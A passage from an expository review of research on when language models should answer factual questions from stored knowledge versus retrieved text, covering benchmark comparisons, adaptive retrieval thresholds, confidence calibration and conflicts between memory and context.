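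Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA, giving them the top-ranked paragraph for each question from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With paragraphs chosen by Contriever, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo beat GPT-3 answering from memory, although GPT-3 is about 65 times larger. This was true both on PopQA as a whole and on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

Retrieval also raised GPT-3's own accuracy, by 7 points. But it spoiled many answers along the way, as a breakdown of the questions shows.

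| GPT-3's result | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only from memory | 10% | 14% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time when the paragraph contained the answer and about 10% of the time when it didn't. It would have got 22% of the questions in the second group right from memory, so a paragraph without the answer roughly halved its accuracy on them.

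This gives a simple condition for when a lookup pays. Let r be the chance that the search finds a paragraph with the answer, a the model's accuracy when it does, b its accuracy when it doesn't, and m its accuracy from memory. Retrieval wins when

r × a + (1 − r) × b > m, which is the same as r > (m − b) ÷ (a − b)

For GPT-3 on all of PopQA, m is 0.34, so the search had to succeed about 32% of the time to be worth using, and it succeeded 42% of the time. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, where GPT-3 scored 19% from memory, 12% would have been enough. If GPT-3 could answer 80% of some set of questions from memory, the search would have to succeed 95% of the time. These thresholds are rough, since a and b probably differ between popular and rare facts, but they fit the results. Retrieval clearly helped on less popular subjects, while GPT-3's memory did as well or better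 on the most popular ones.

### Common and rare subjects, common and rare relations

WiTQA allows a finer comparison because it separates common from rare relations as well as subjects. Maekawa and colleagues tried several search programs and gave each model the top passage. Retrieval raised the accuracy of small and medium models by up to 49.2%, but lowered it for some of the largest models, from the Llama 2 and GPT families. Part of that loss occurred because the GPT models often replied that the passage didn't contain the information, even when they might have answered correctly without it.

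The researchers also gave every model a passage known to support the answer. All ten improved, and Flan-T5-small, with only 60 million parameters, scored 78.1%. These passages were unusually good, because nearly all the questions had passed a check that GPT-3.5 could answer them from the passage. Still, a model that small can store very few facts, so its score shows that a simple lookup needs little stored knowledge when the model has the right passage.

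To see which models need retrieval, Maekawa and colleagues split the questions into four groups and compared each model's accuracy from memory with how often BM25's top passage contained the answer.

| Subject | Subject with this relation | Example | Models that BM25 should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Which country is Chicago in? | Small ones |
| Common | Rare | Where did George H. W. Bush study? | Small ones and some medium ones |
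| Rare | Common | Which country is a little-known town in? | Small ones and some medium ones |
| Rare | Rare | Where did Ellen Litman study? | All |

The Bush question is in the hardest group for a search program. BM25's top passage contained the answer to fewer than 60% of the questions in this group. Many passages mention Bush, but few are about Bush's education, which is how the passage about the Bush presidential library came to change GPT-3.5's answer from Yale to Texas A&M. A rare subject such as Litman is easier to search for, because almost any page that mentions the name is about the right person.

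The table's results depend on using BM25 for search, though. In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two search programs trained on question sets, found the answer more often than any model remembered it. The finding that large models don't need to look up popular facts therefore came partly from using a weak search program. Much of the training for GTR and BGE used questions about Wikipedia, so they may do less well elsewhere.

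Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a model with retrieval still needs to see a fact many times in training. They gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose steeply, most on facts with few relevant training documents. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people given the text had. With three paragraphs chosen by BM25, the models scored higher than without outside text at every level of rarity, and again gained most on rare facts. BM25 was slightly worse at finding text for facts that few documents mention, so accuracy still depended partly on how often people write about a fact.

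### Searching more than once

All of these systems searched once. Newer assistants can read the results, rewrite the query and search again. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated searching with 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia, such as who qualifies for a benefit or when a form is due. Each question has eight options, and a model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Ten models answered from memory, then with one retrieval, then with up to three rounds of searching.

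Retrieving text once raised accuracy by less than 1 point on average over answering from memory, while retrieving several times raised it by 10 points. The table shows eight of the ten models, and some of its figures for answering from memory are calculated from published differences.

| Model | From memory | With up to three rounds of search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.5% | 62.4% |
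| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 55.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.7% | 51.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.0% | 55.3% |

Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of the same questions, so most of the answers could be found by searching. Liu and colleagues re-asked every question a model had missed, with search off and the right government page supplied. Each model still missed fewer than 5% of them, so these models can nearly always read the page correctly. On average, 34.5% of the original errors came from not searching at all, and 37.6% from searching without finding the page. In most of the rest, the model found the right page but still answered wrongly, perhaps because other pages distracted it.

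In *CIVI*, search fails far more often than reading. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports the same for harder questions that need long searches. The agents' accuracy rose and fell with how many of the right documents they found.

Looking a fact up helps more when the answer is too specialised for the model to remember and the right document is certain to be available. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own computers, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters was given 199 questions about scientific papers in the system's own collection. It answered 38.7% correctly without tools, 87.4% with them, and 66.3% with only local tools and no internet access.

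The largest change is on SimpleQA. According to OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 90% and 88%. The ordinary versions had scored 38% and 9% from memory, so search cut the gap between the two models from about 30 points to 2. Some of the remaining errors may come from SimpleQA's answer key, in which Haas and colleagues found wrong answers.

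*The FACTS Leaderboard* shows a similar pattern for 15 models released by late 2025. Its closed-book scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, and its scores with search from 60.0% to 83.8%. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% from memory and 67.9% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% and 83.8%. The closed-book and search tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped. Many of the search questions need several facts, which makes them harder to look up than most, and the researchers dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Still, the narrower range of scores with search suggests that search narrows the gap in accuracy between models that remember many facts and those that remember few.

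### Small models that search against large ones that don't

A small model with search can beat a large one without it. Dao and Vu built Jan-nano from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained using a simulated search engine and rewarding correct answers. On SimpleQA, Jan-nano scored 83.2% with web search, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% from memory.

In the same comparison, the original Qwen3 model with the same search tools scored only 59.2%, so having a search engine was not enough to beat GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 78.2% with search. Training the small model to search well raised its score by 24 points, more than the 19-point gap between the original Qwen3 model and DeepSeek's much larger one. The systems used different search tools and settings, so differences of a few points mean little.

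*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, because all nine models used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search program, with up to ten searches per question. The table shows accuracy on answerable questions.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, 3 billion parameters | 35.0% | 54.2% |
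| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2, about 1 trillion | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Average of all nine models | 55.5% | 68.8% |

Llama 3.2 is more than 300 times smaller than Kimi K2, but with search it beat Kimi K2 without search by only 2 points. Hermes 3 with search did not beat Kimi K2 without it. When Kimi K2 could also search, it was 8 points ahead of Llama 3.2.

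Search doesn't always make up for a weaker model. In *CIVI*, GPT-5.4-mini with search scored 57.2%, below the full GPT-5.4 from memory at 60.4%. The multiple-choice questions may favour a large model that can rule out implausible options without knowing the rule in question. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

By default, small models also search less often than large models and find less, although they know less and so need to search more, according to *Search, Do not Guess* (2026). Even after the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate a larger model's successful searches, it searched 1.9 times per question and scored 47.9%, while the larger model searched 3.0 times and scored 60.3%. When they gave the small model evidence from successful searches, its score rose to 74.7%. This is an upper limit, because the evidence came only from searches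 that ended in a right answer. The result still suggests that the model could read well enough and that finding the pages was the problem.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026), accuracy rose reliably with more searches, up to about three. A small model can overtake a large one by searching more, as long as the large one doesn't also search more. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one page, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 75.3% with unlimited searches, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.2% with one search and 86.1% with two.

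### Do searches still spoil answers about popular facts?

None of the newer comparisons sorts its questions by popularity, so the evidence that wrong pages now do less harm is indirect. The best evidence is that all nine models tested by Xie and colleagues answered more questions correctly with search in each of three categories. If wrong pages still spoiled answers as often as they did for GPT-3, at least some of the larger models should have done worse with search in at least one category.

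One reason may be that some assistants rarely look up what they already know. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with widely known answers, such as which agreement regulates the arms trade. Without search, five commercial models each answered between 98.5% and 99.5% correctly. When they could search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each did so on only two of the 200 questions, so a wrong page had almost no chance to mislead them.

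Always adding one passage may well still do harm. In *CIVI*, ten recent models gained less than 1 point on average from a single retrieval. Either the search almost never found a useful page, or it turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Gemini 3 Flash lost 4 points when it could search. It searched on only 13.5% of the questions, so those searches may have turned many right answers wrong, or the search instructions may have changed how it answered the rest.

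The quality of the search tool also matters for strong models. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on recent news, ran the same models with the researchers' own search system and with the model developers' search tools. GPT-5.2 did 16% better with OpenAI's tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 42% worse with Anthropic's. The researchers could only guess why, because the companies publish few details about their tools.

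Comparing current models' PopQA scores with search always on to their closed-book scores, at each level of popularity, would settle the question with little effort. The formula above suggests that a model that remembers 99% of a set of popular facts can gain at most 1 point from search, and could lose more than that if the search fails even occasionally.

### What stored facts are still good for

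Answering from memory is faster and cheaper. Reading a fetched paragraph almost doubled the time that GPT-Neo 6B took to answer a PopQA question. In 2025, OpenAI charged $30 per thousand queries for GPT-4o's search version, or 3 cents each. Xie and colleagues measured resource use per correct response, counting every token a model writes as 1, every token it reads as a quarter and every search as 500. Search doubled the average, from 382 to 765. For o4-mini, accuracy stopped rising after about seven searches, but resource use kept climbing. OpenAI's "deep research" system, which searches at length before it writes a report, used 221 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o mini without search. Hard questions can also take a long time because they need many searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the median number of searches per question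 was between 14 and 33, depending on the agent.

Stored facts should also help a model write good queries. If someone asks for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's husband, a model that has memorised that he was John Lennon can search for Lennon's birthplace directly, while a model without that fact needs an extra search. Gemini 3 Pro fits this idea, since it had the highest closed-book and search scores on *The FACTS Leaderboard* and made fewer searches per question than the other top models. But the rest of the leaderboard fits it poorly. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.5 across all 15 models and about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second from memory but thirteenth with search. Jan-nano's gain from training also suggests that a model's skill at searching matters more than how many facts it has stored.

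The evidence that memorised facts help a model judge sources is weaker still. A model that half remembers a fact should detect when a page contradicts it, but GPT-3.5 had memorised where Bush studied and still followed a page that was wrong. In *CIVI*, official government sites made up between 63% and 71% of the pages each model cited, on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was in the lower half of that range, and GPT-5.4-mini was near the top. Training therefore seems able to instil a preference for official sources whether or not a model has memorised many facts.

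Memory seems to help a model notice that a question is faulty. Half of Xie and colleagues' questions have no correct answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. A model must already know that tigers bear live young, or that there are two Georgias, to see the problem. Without search, the nine models handled 54.7% of such questions properly, by declining to answer or pointing out the problem. With search they handled 47.7%, because they looked for an answer and often gave one. Hermes 3 fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the larger Kimi K2 hardly changed. Large models may therefore be better protected, although Llama 3.2, which is as small as Hermes 3, lost only 4 points.

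Karpathy wants a small model but still thinks that reasoning needs some stored knowledge. Answers that combine several looked-up facts are fragile because every lookup has to succeed. One question on *The FACTS Leaderboard* asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the 1960 Olympics. If each lookup succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. In *Search, Do not Guess*, the larger model often relied on its own knowledge even when it could search.

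That does not show that stored facts make a model reason better, because in every comparison the large model has both more knowledge and more skill than the small one, and nobody has yet varied one without the other. Researchers could test this by training two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with a set of facts removed, then giving both the same training in search. If the model trained on the full text did better on questions that combine several of the removed facts, even though both models could look them up, stored facts would be helping the reasoning itself.

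### Facts that change, and answers people can check

A model's parameters can't contain facts that became true after its training ended. Pathirage and Srijomkwan took 200 questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training, as far as they could tell. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. Without search, GPT-5 mini answered 37% correctly and Grok 4 Fast 24%, partly by guessing among four options. With search, both reached 83%. Some of the remaining errors were on flawed questions that referred to an article without naming it.

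Having a search tool was not enough here either, because Mistral Small searched for only a fifth of the news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly but scored 42% overall. On another 90 questions, it said that it lacked the information but did not search for it.

Facts that change are also hard to update in a model's parameters. Davidson and colleagues found that retrained models may go on accepting the old answer. A search system only needs an up-to-date page. This matters most for questions like those in *CIVI*, because governments often change fees, deadlines and eligibility rules, and a model answering from memory may give last year's.

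A looked-up answer can also come with a link. OpenAI's search models cite the pages they used, so a reader can quickly check a surprising claim, while an answer from memory has no source to check. However, a link doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because *CIVI* showed that models can find the right page and still get the answer wrong. In *LiveNewsBench*, every model searched more often than it opened a page, which suggests that models often answer from the short extracts in the search results and may cite pages they haven't read in full.

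## How a system chooses between its memory and a retrieved text

A system that can answer from memory or from a retrieved text must decide whether to search. If it finds a page that contradicts what the model has stored, it must also decide which of the two to use.

### Searching only for obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule called adaptive retrieval. The system gives the model a retrieved paragraph if the subject's Wikipedia page gets fewer monthly visits than a set threshold. Otherwise the model answers from memory.

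To set the popularity threshold, the researchers ran each model with and without retrieval on a development set, which is a set of questions used for tuning and not for the final score. For each candidate threshold, they calculated how accurate a system would be if it used the retrieved answer below the threshold and the remembered answer above it, and they kept the threshold with the highest accuracy. They did this separately for each of PopQA's 16 relations, which is sensible because popularity predicts accuracy much better for some relations than for others.

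Retrieving text only for less popular subjects improved PopQA results by up to 10%. The best system scored 46.5%, about 5 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. For less popular subjects, this system gave GPT-3 a paragraph chosen by Contriever. For the others, GPT-3 wrote a short background passage before answering. Retrieving fewer paragraphs also halved the cost of using GPT-3. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, it saved 15% with no loss of accuracy.

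Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their best thresholds were so high that they searched for almost every question. GPT-3 with BM25 searched for only 40% of them.

Maekawa and colleagues built a similar rule on their two counts, one for the subject alone and one for the subject with the relation. Their system searches only if both counts are low. They set the thresholds for each relation on half of WiTQA's questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. Accuracy rose by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4 compared with always or never using BM25. GPT-4 searched for 27.7% of the questions and the smaller Llama 2 70B for 43.0%.

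Both rules were tested on questions whose subject and relation the researchers already knew, because they had made the questions from triples. A system that answers real users must first identify the subject and relation, and some questions involve several subjects.

### A worked example

Suppose a system answers questions about who directed a film, and the questions are divided equally among five bands of popularity. The figures in the table are invented. For simplicity, both models answer 60% of questions correctly whenever they have a retrieved paragraph.

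| Monthly page views | Small model, from memory | Large model, from memory | Either model, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25% | 65% | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Over 100,000 | 75% | 95% | 60% |

The small model does better with search in every band except the top one, so its threshold is 100,000 views. With the rule it scores (4 × 60 + 75) ÷ 5 = 63%, only 3 points more than if it always searched.

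The large model does better from memory than with search at 1,000 views or more, so its threshold is 1,000. With that threshold, it searches for 40% of the questions and scores 73%, compared with 60% if it always searched and 59% if it never did. It would score only 67% with the small model's threshold, so anyone who replaces the model in such a system has to set the thresholds again.

Better search moves the threshold in the opposite direction. If the paragraph led to a right answer 90% of the time, the large model should search in every band but the top one. It would then score 91%, one point more than if it always searched. Mallen and colleagues' rule could improve accuracy more because their search failed more often than it succeeded.

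### The most that choosing can gain

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, prove a limit on how much a system can gain by choosing between its memory and a retrieved text. Retrieval corrects some answers that the model would have got wrong from memory and spoils some that it would have got right. A system that always chose correctly would be right whenever either route was right, so its accuracy would equal the accuracy from memory plus the share of answers corrected, or equivalently the accuracy with retrieval plus the share spoiled. The most any system can gain over the better of always and never retrieving is therefore the smaller of those two shares.

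On PopQA, Contriever's paragraphs corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. Choosing perfectly between memory and retrieval for each question would therefore have scored 51%, 10 points more than always searching. The popularity rule achieved about half of that gain, scoring 46.5%, though the comparison is inexact because GPT-3 also wrote passages for itself.

Dong and colleagues measured these shares for two newer models, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Giving the smaller model five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer spoiled only 2–4% of its answers, so a system could safely search every time. Passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages did more damage. On TriviaQA, they spoiled 13% of the smaller model's answers and rescued 15%. For the larger model, they spoiled 16% and rescued 9%, which lowered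 its accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%. So a single search can still make a fairly recent model worse on familiar questions, at least when the search program is weak and the model cannot search again.

### Searching when the model is unsure

Page views measure how well known a subject is, not whether a particular model has stored a particular fact. Many newer systems instead use the model's own confidence. The model first answers from memory, and the system searches only if the model gave that answer a low probability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods that use uncertainty or related signals, and found that simple estimates often perform as well as elaborate systems.

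They compared this method with systems that read the same average number of passages but did not use the question to decide when to search, such as one that searched for a random half of the questions. With an average of one passage for every two questions, choosing by confidence scored higher in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With one or more passages per question, it gained much only on the Wikipedia index, by at most 5.1 points. That gain was for the smaller model on TriviaQA, which skipped the search for 61% of the questions.

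A common measure of such a signal is the AUROC. Here it is the probability that the signal correctly ranks two randomly chosen questions, one that a model answered correctly only with a passage and one that it answered correctly only without the passage. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored between 0.63 and 0.74 at identifying questions that needed a first passage. It scored between 0.44 and 0.58 at identifying those that needed five passages instead of one, so it is nearly useless for deciding how many passages to use.

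Checking the model's confidence also takes time that a popularity rule doesn't, because the model has to write an answer from memory first. On TriviaQA this took the smaller model about 107 milliseconds, while fetching a Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132. The check therefore saves time only if the system then skips at least about four searches in five. When Dong and colleagues allowed every method the same time, confidence kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings.

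The probabilities behind a commercial model's answers are often unavailable, so a system has to prompt the model for a confidence estimate. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) prompted GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system searched if the confidence was below a threshold. The table shows averages over the three models and 3,000 questions, with answers scored by word overlap (F1).

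| Method | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search when unsure | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

Searching when unsure gave the best answers and used a fifth fewer passages, but it needed 28% more tokens than always searching because of the extra confidence check. However, across 18 combinations of model and question set, it was significantly better than always searching in only two and significantly worse in one.

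The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, which means the model searches unless its stated confidence is 100%. As a result, GPT-5.5 searched for at least 95% of the questions in every set.

### How often models misjudge what they know

The high thresholds reflect overconfidence. GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 85%, but its answers exactly matched the expected ones only 36% of the time. The figures were 88% and 38% for Gemini, and 66% and 23% for Claude. Strict marking probably explains only part of these gaps, which range from 40 to 50 percentage points.

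Overconfidence alone does little harm here, because a system can raise its confidence threshold to compensate. A model that is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones is a worse problem. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, tested on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

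| Questions | From memory | Always searching | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The model's confidence was informative on the two question sets where search made little difference, but not on the specialist questions, where search helped most. Four other measures of uncertainty also failed on the specialist questions. One was to ask the model five times and check whether its answers agreed, but it often gave the same wrong answer each time.

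Part of this failure was unavoidable. The specialist questions have ten options, so guessing scores 10%, and no measure of confidence can predict which guesses will be lucky. But five larger models, of 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, answered between 30.5% and 57.5% of these questions correctly, and the AUROC of their stated confidence was still only 0.41 to 0.61. These figures are rough because each comes from only 200 questions. She and colleagues recommend always searching when nobody has checked a model's confidence on the kind of question it will get. This is good advice in medicine, where a missed fact can do far more harm than a slower reply.

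On more ordinary factual questions, larger models are better at judging whether they can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models of several sizes whether they could answer each question, and compared the replies with how well the models did. The AUROC was 0.52 for the model with 500 million parameters, 0.74 for 3 billion and 0.82 for 32 billion. The smallest models, which most need to search, are therefore the worst at recognising when they need to. This supports the decision in *Evolve* not to let a small model judge whether to search.

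Factors other than size also affect how well a model can judge its own answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also found that the largest models' confidence matched their accuracy best, but Google's newer Gemma 3 models did worse than the original Gemma. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best at judging its own answers.

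Teaching a model new facts can also damage its self-knowledge. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC fell in six. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 39% to 51% accuracy while its AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, almost to chance. Further training after the update, in which the models learned to judge their own answers, repaired the damage. A confidence threshold therefore needs checking after every update, even if accuracy improved.

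### Training a model to decide

Some developers train the model itself to decide when to search. If training rewards only right answers, the model learns to search every time. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, a model trained this way, in *AdaSearch*. The version with 7 billion parameters searched for every test question, although it could have answered 28% of them from memory. When training slightly reduced the reward for each search, the model instead skipped searches it needed.

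AdaSearch trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model practises answering both from memory and with search. In the second, it answers each training question from memory several times, and the question is labelled answerable from memory if at least half of the answers are right. The model then learns to write out its reasoning and predict that label. When a user asks a question, the model makes this prediction first and searches only if it predicts that it can't answer from memory.

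With this training, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 42.8% on PopQA. The same model scored 43.9% when trained to search freely, though in practice it always searched, and 17.3% when trained to answer from memory. Across seven question sets, AdaSearch lowered accuracy by about 2 points and cut unnecessary searches by 34–38%.

The model still made poor decisions on individual questions. When it chose not to search, it answered correctly from memory only 45% of the time, compared with 53% for a Llama model of the same size. This lowered the overall score only slightly, probably because search would have failed on many of those questions too.

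More reasoning doesn't seem to improve the choice either. Xie and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini with search at low and high reasoning effort. High effort used nearly three times as many resources per correct response, but the share of questions the model handled properly, including those it should have declined, was 60.0%, compared with 60.4% at low effort.

### When the text contradicts the memory

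A retrieved text may contradict what the model has memorised. In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick studied this in small Pythia and GPT-2 models, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They found that a model was more likely to answer Warsaw if its training text mentioned the country often.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They made 47,299 prompts by pairing each of 218 countries with other countries' capitals, and also tested five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book. On average across the six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time.

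Larger models kept the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between a model's size and how often it did so was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model did it more often than every smaller one. But a model can't keep an answer that it never memorised, and the correlation was highest, at about 0.8, for authors and company founders, which the small models mostly didn't know even without a false statement. For capitals and official languages, which most of the models know, it was 0.48 and 0.43. These two figures better show how size affects a model's reliance on its memory, and they suggest a moderate effect.

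Of the 31 models, 17 also gave the memorised answer clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia gave the real capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most-mentioned tenth. The pattern disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, which were trained on far more text, may have firmly memorised the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. A simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter version is that it almost never gave the real capital with this wording, so a country's frequency could make little difference.

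The wording of the question mattered far more than size or frequency. With the question-and-answer wording above, Qwen3 14B gave the real capital 0% of the time. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words about another country, the figure was 95%. The largest such change reported in the study's abstract is 80 points, but its detailed results reach 95. The change also exceeded 90 points in several other Qwen3 models, while in GPT-2 it was between 7 and 16 points.

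The false text had more influence when it was longer. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. All 31 models then followed the text more often, typically by 19 percentage points, and the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 went from 39% to 97%. Repeating the single sentence also increased its influence, and with two copies the Pythia models gave the false capital 85–97% of the time. These two results are the most directly relevant to retrieval, because a search returns whole passages, and several of them may copy the same mistake.

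These experiments are weak evidence of how a chat assistant treats a web page. The models were not told where the false statement came from, and they had only ten tokens to answer, so they could not reason first. Some may also have treated the false statement as a game to play along with. Still, if a change of wording can move a model from always following the text to almost never following it, there is little point in describing a model as favouring either its memory or its sources.

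### Stale memories and wrong pages

Argentina's men's football team were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that finished training before that match has learned that Argentina are the champions, and a system that always relied on memory would keep giving that answer regardless of the retrieved text. For this question, the model should follow the text.

Always following the retrieved text fails in other cases. When asked where George H.W. Bush studied, GPT-3.5 gave up a correct answer because of a passage about the Bush presidential library that was accurate but didn't answer the question. Other pages contain false statements, which someone may have planted for a model to find.

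Relying on the subject's popularity or the model's confidence would fail in the football case. The World Cup is among the most popular subjects, and a model whose training text named Argentina as champions thousands of times would probably be very sure of the answer, so both methods would wrongly skip the search. They work only for facts that stay the same, such as where a former president studied. A system should therefore first check whether the answer could have changed since the model's training ended. If it could have, the system should search however famous the subject is, and prefer a recent page that answers the question over the model's memory.
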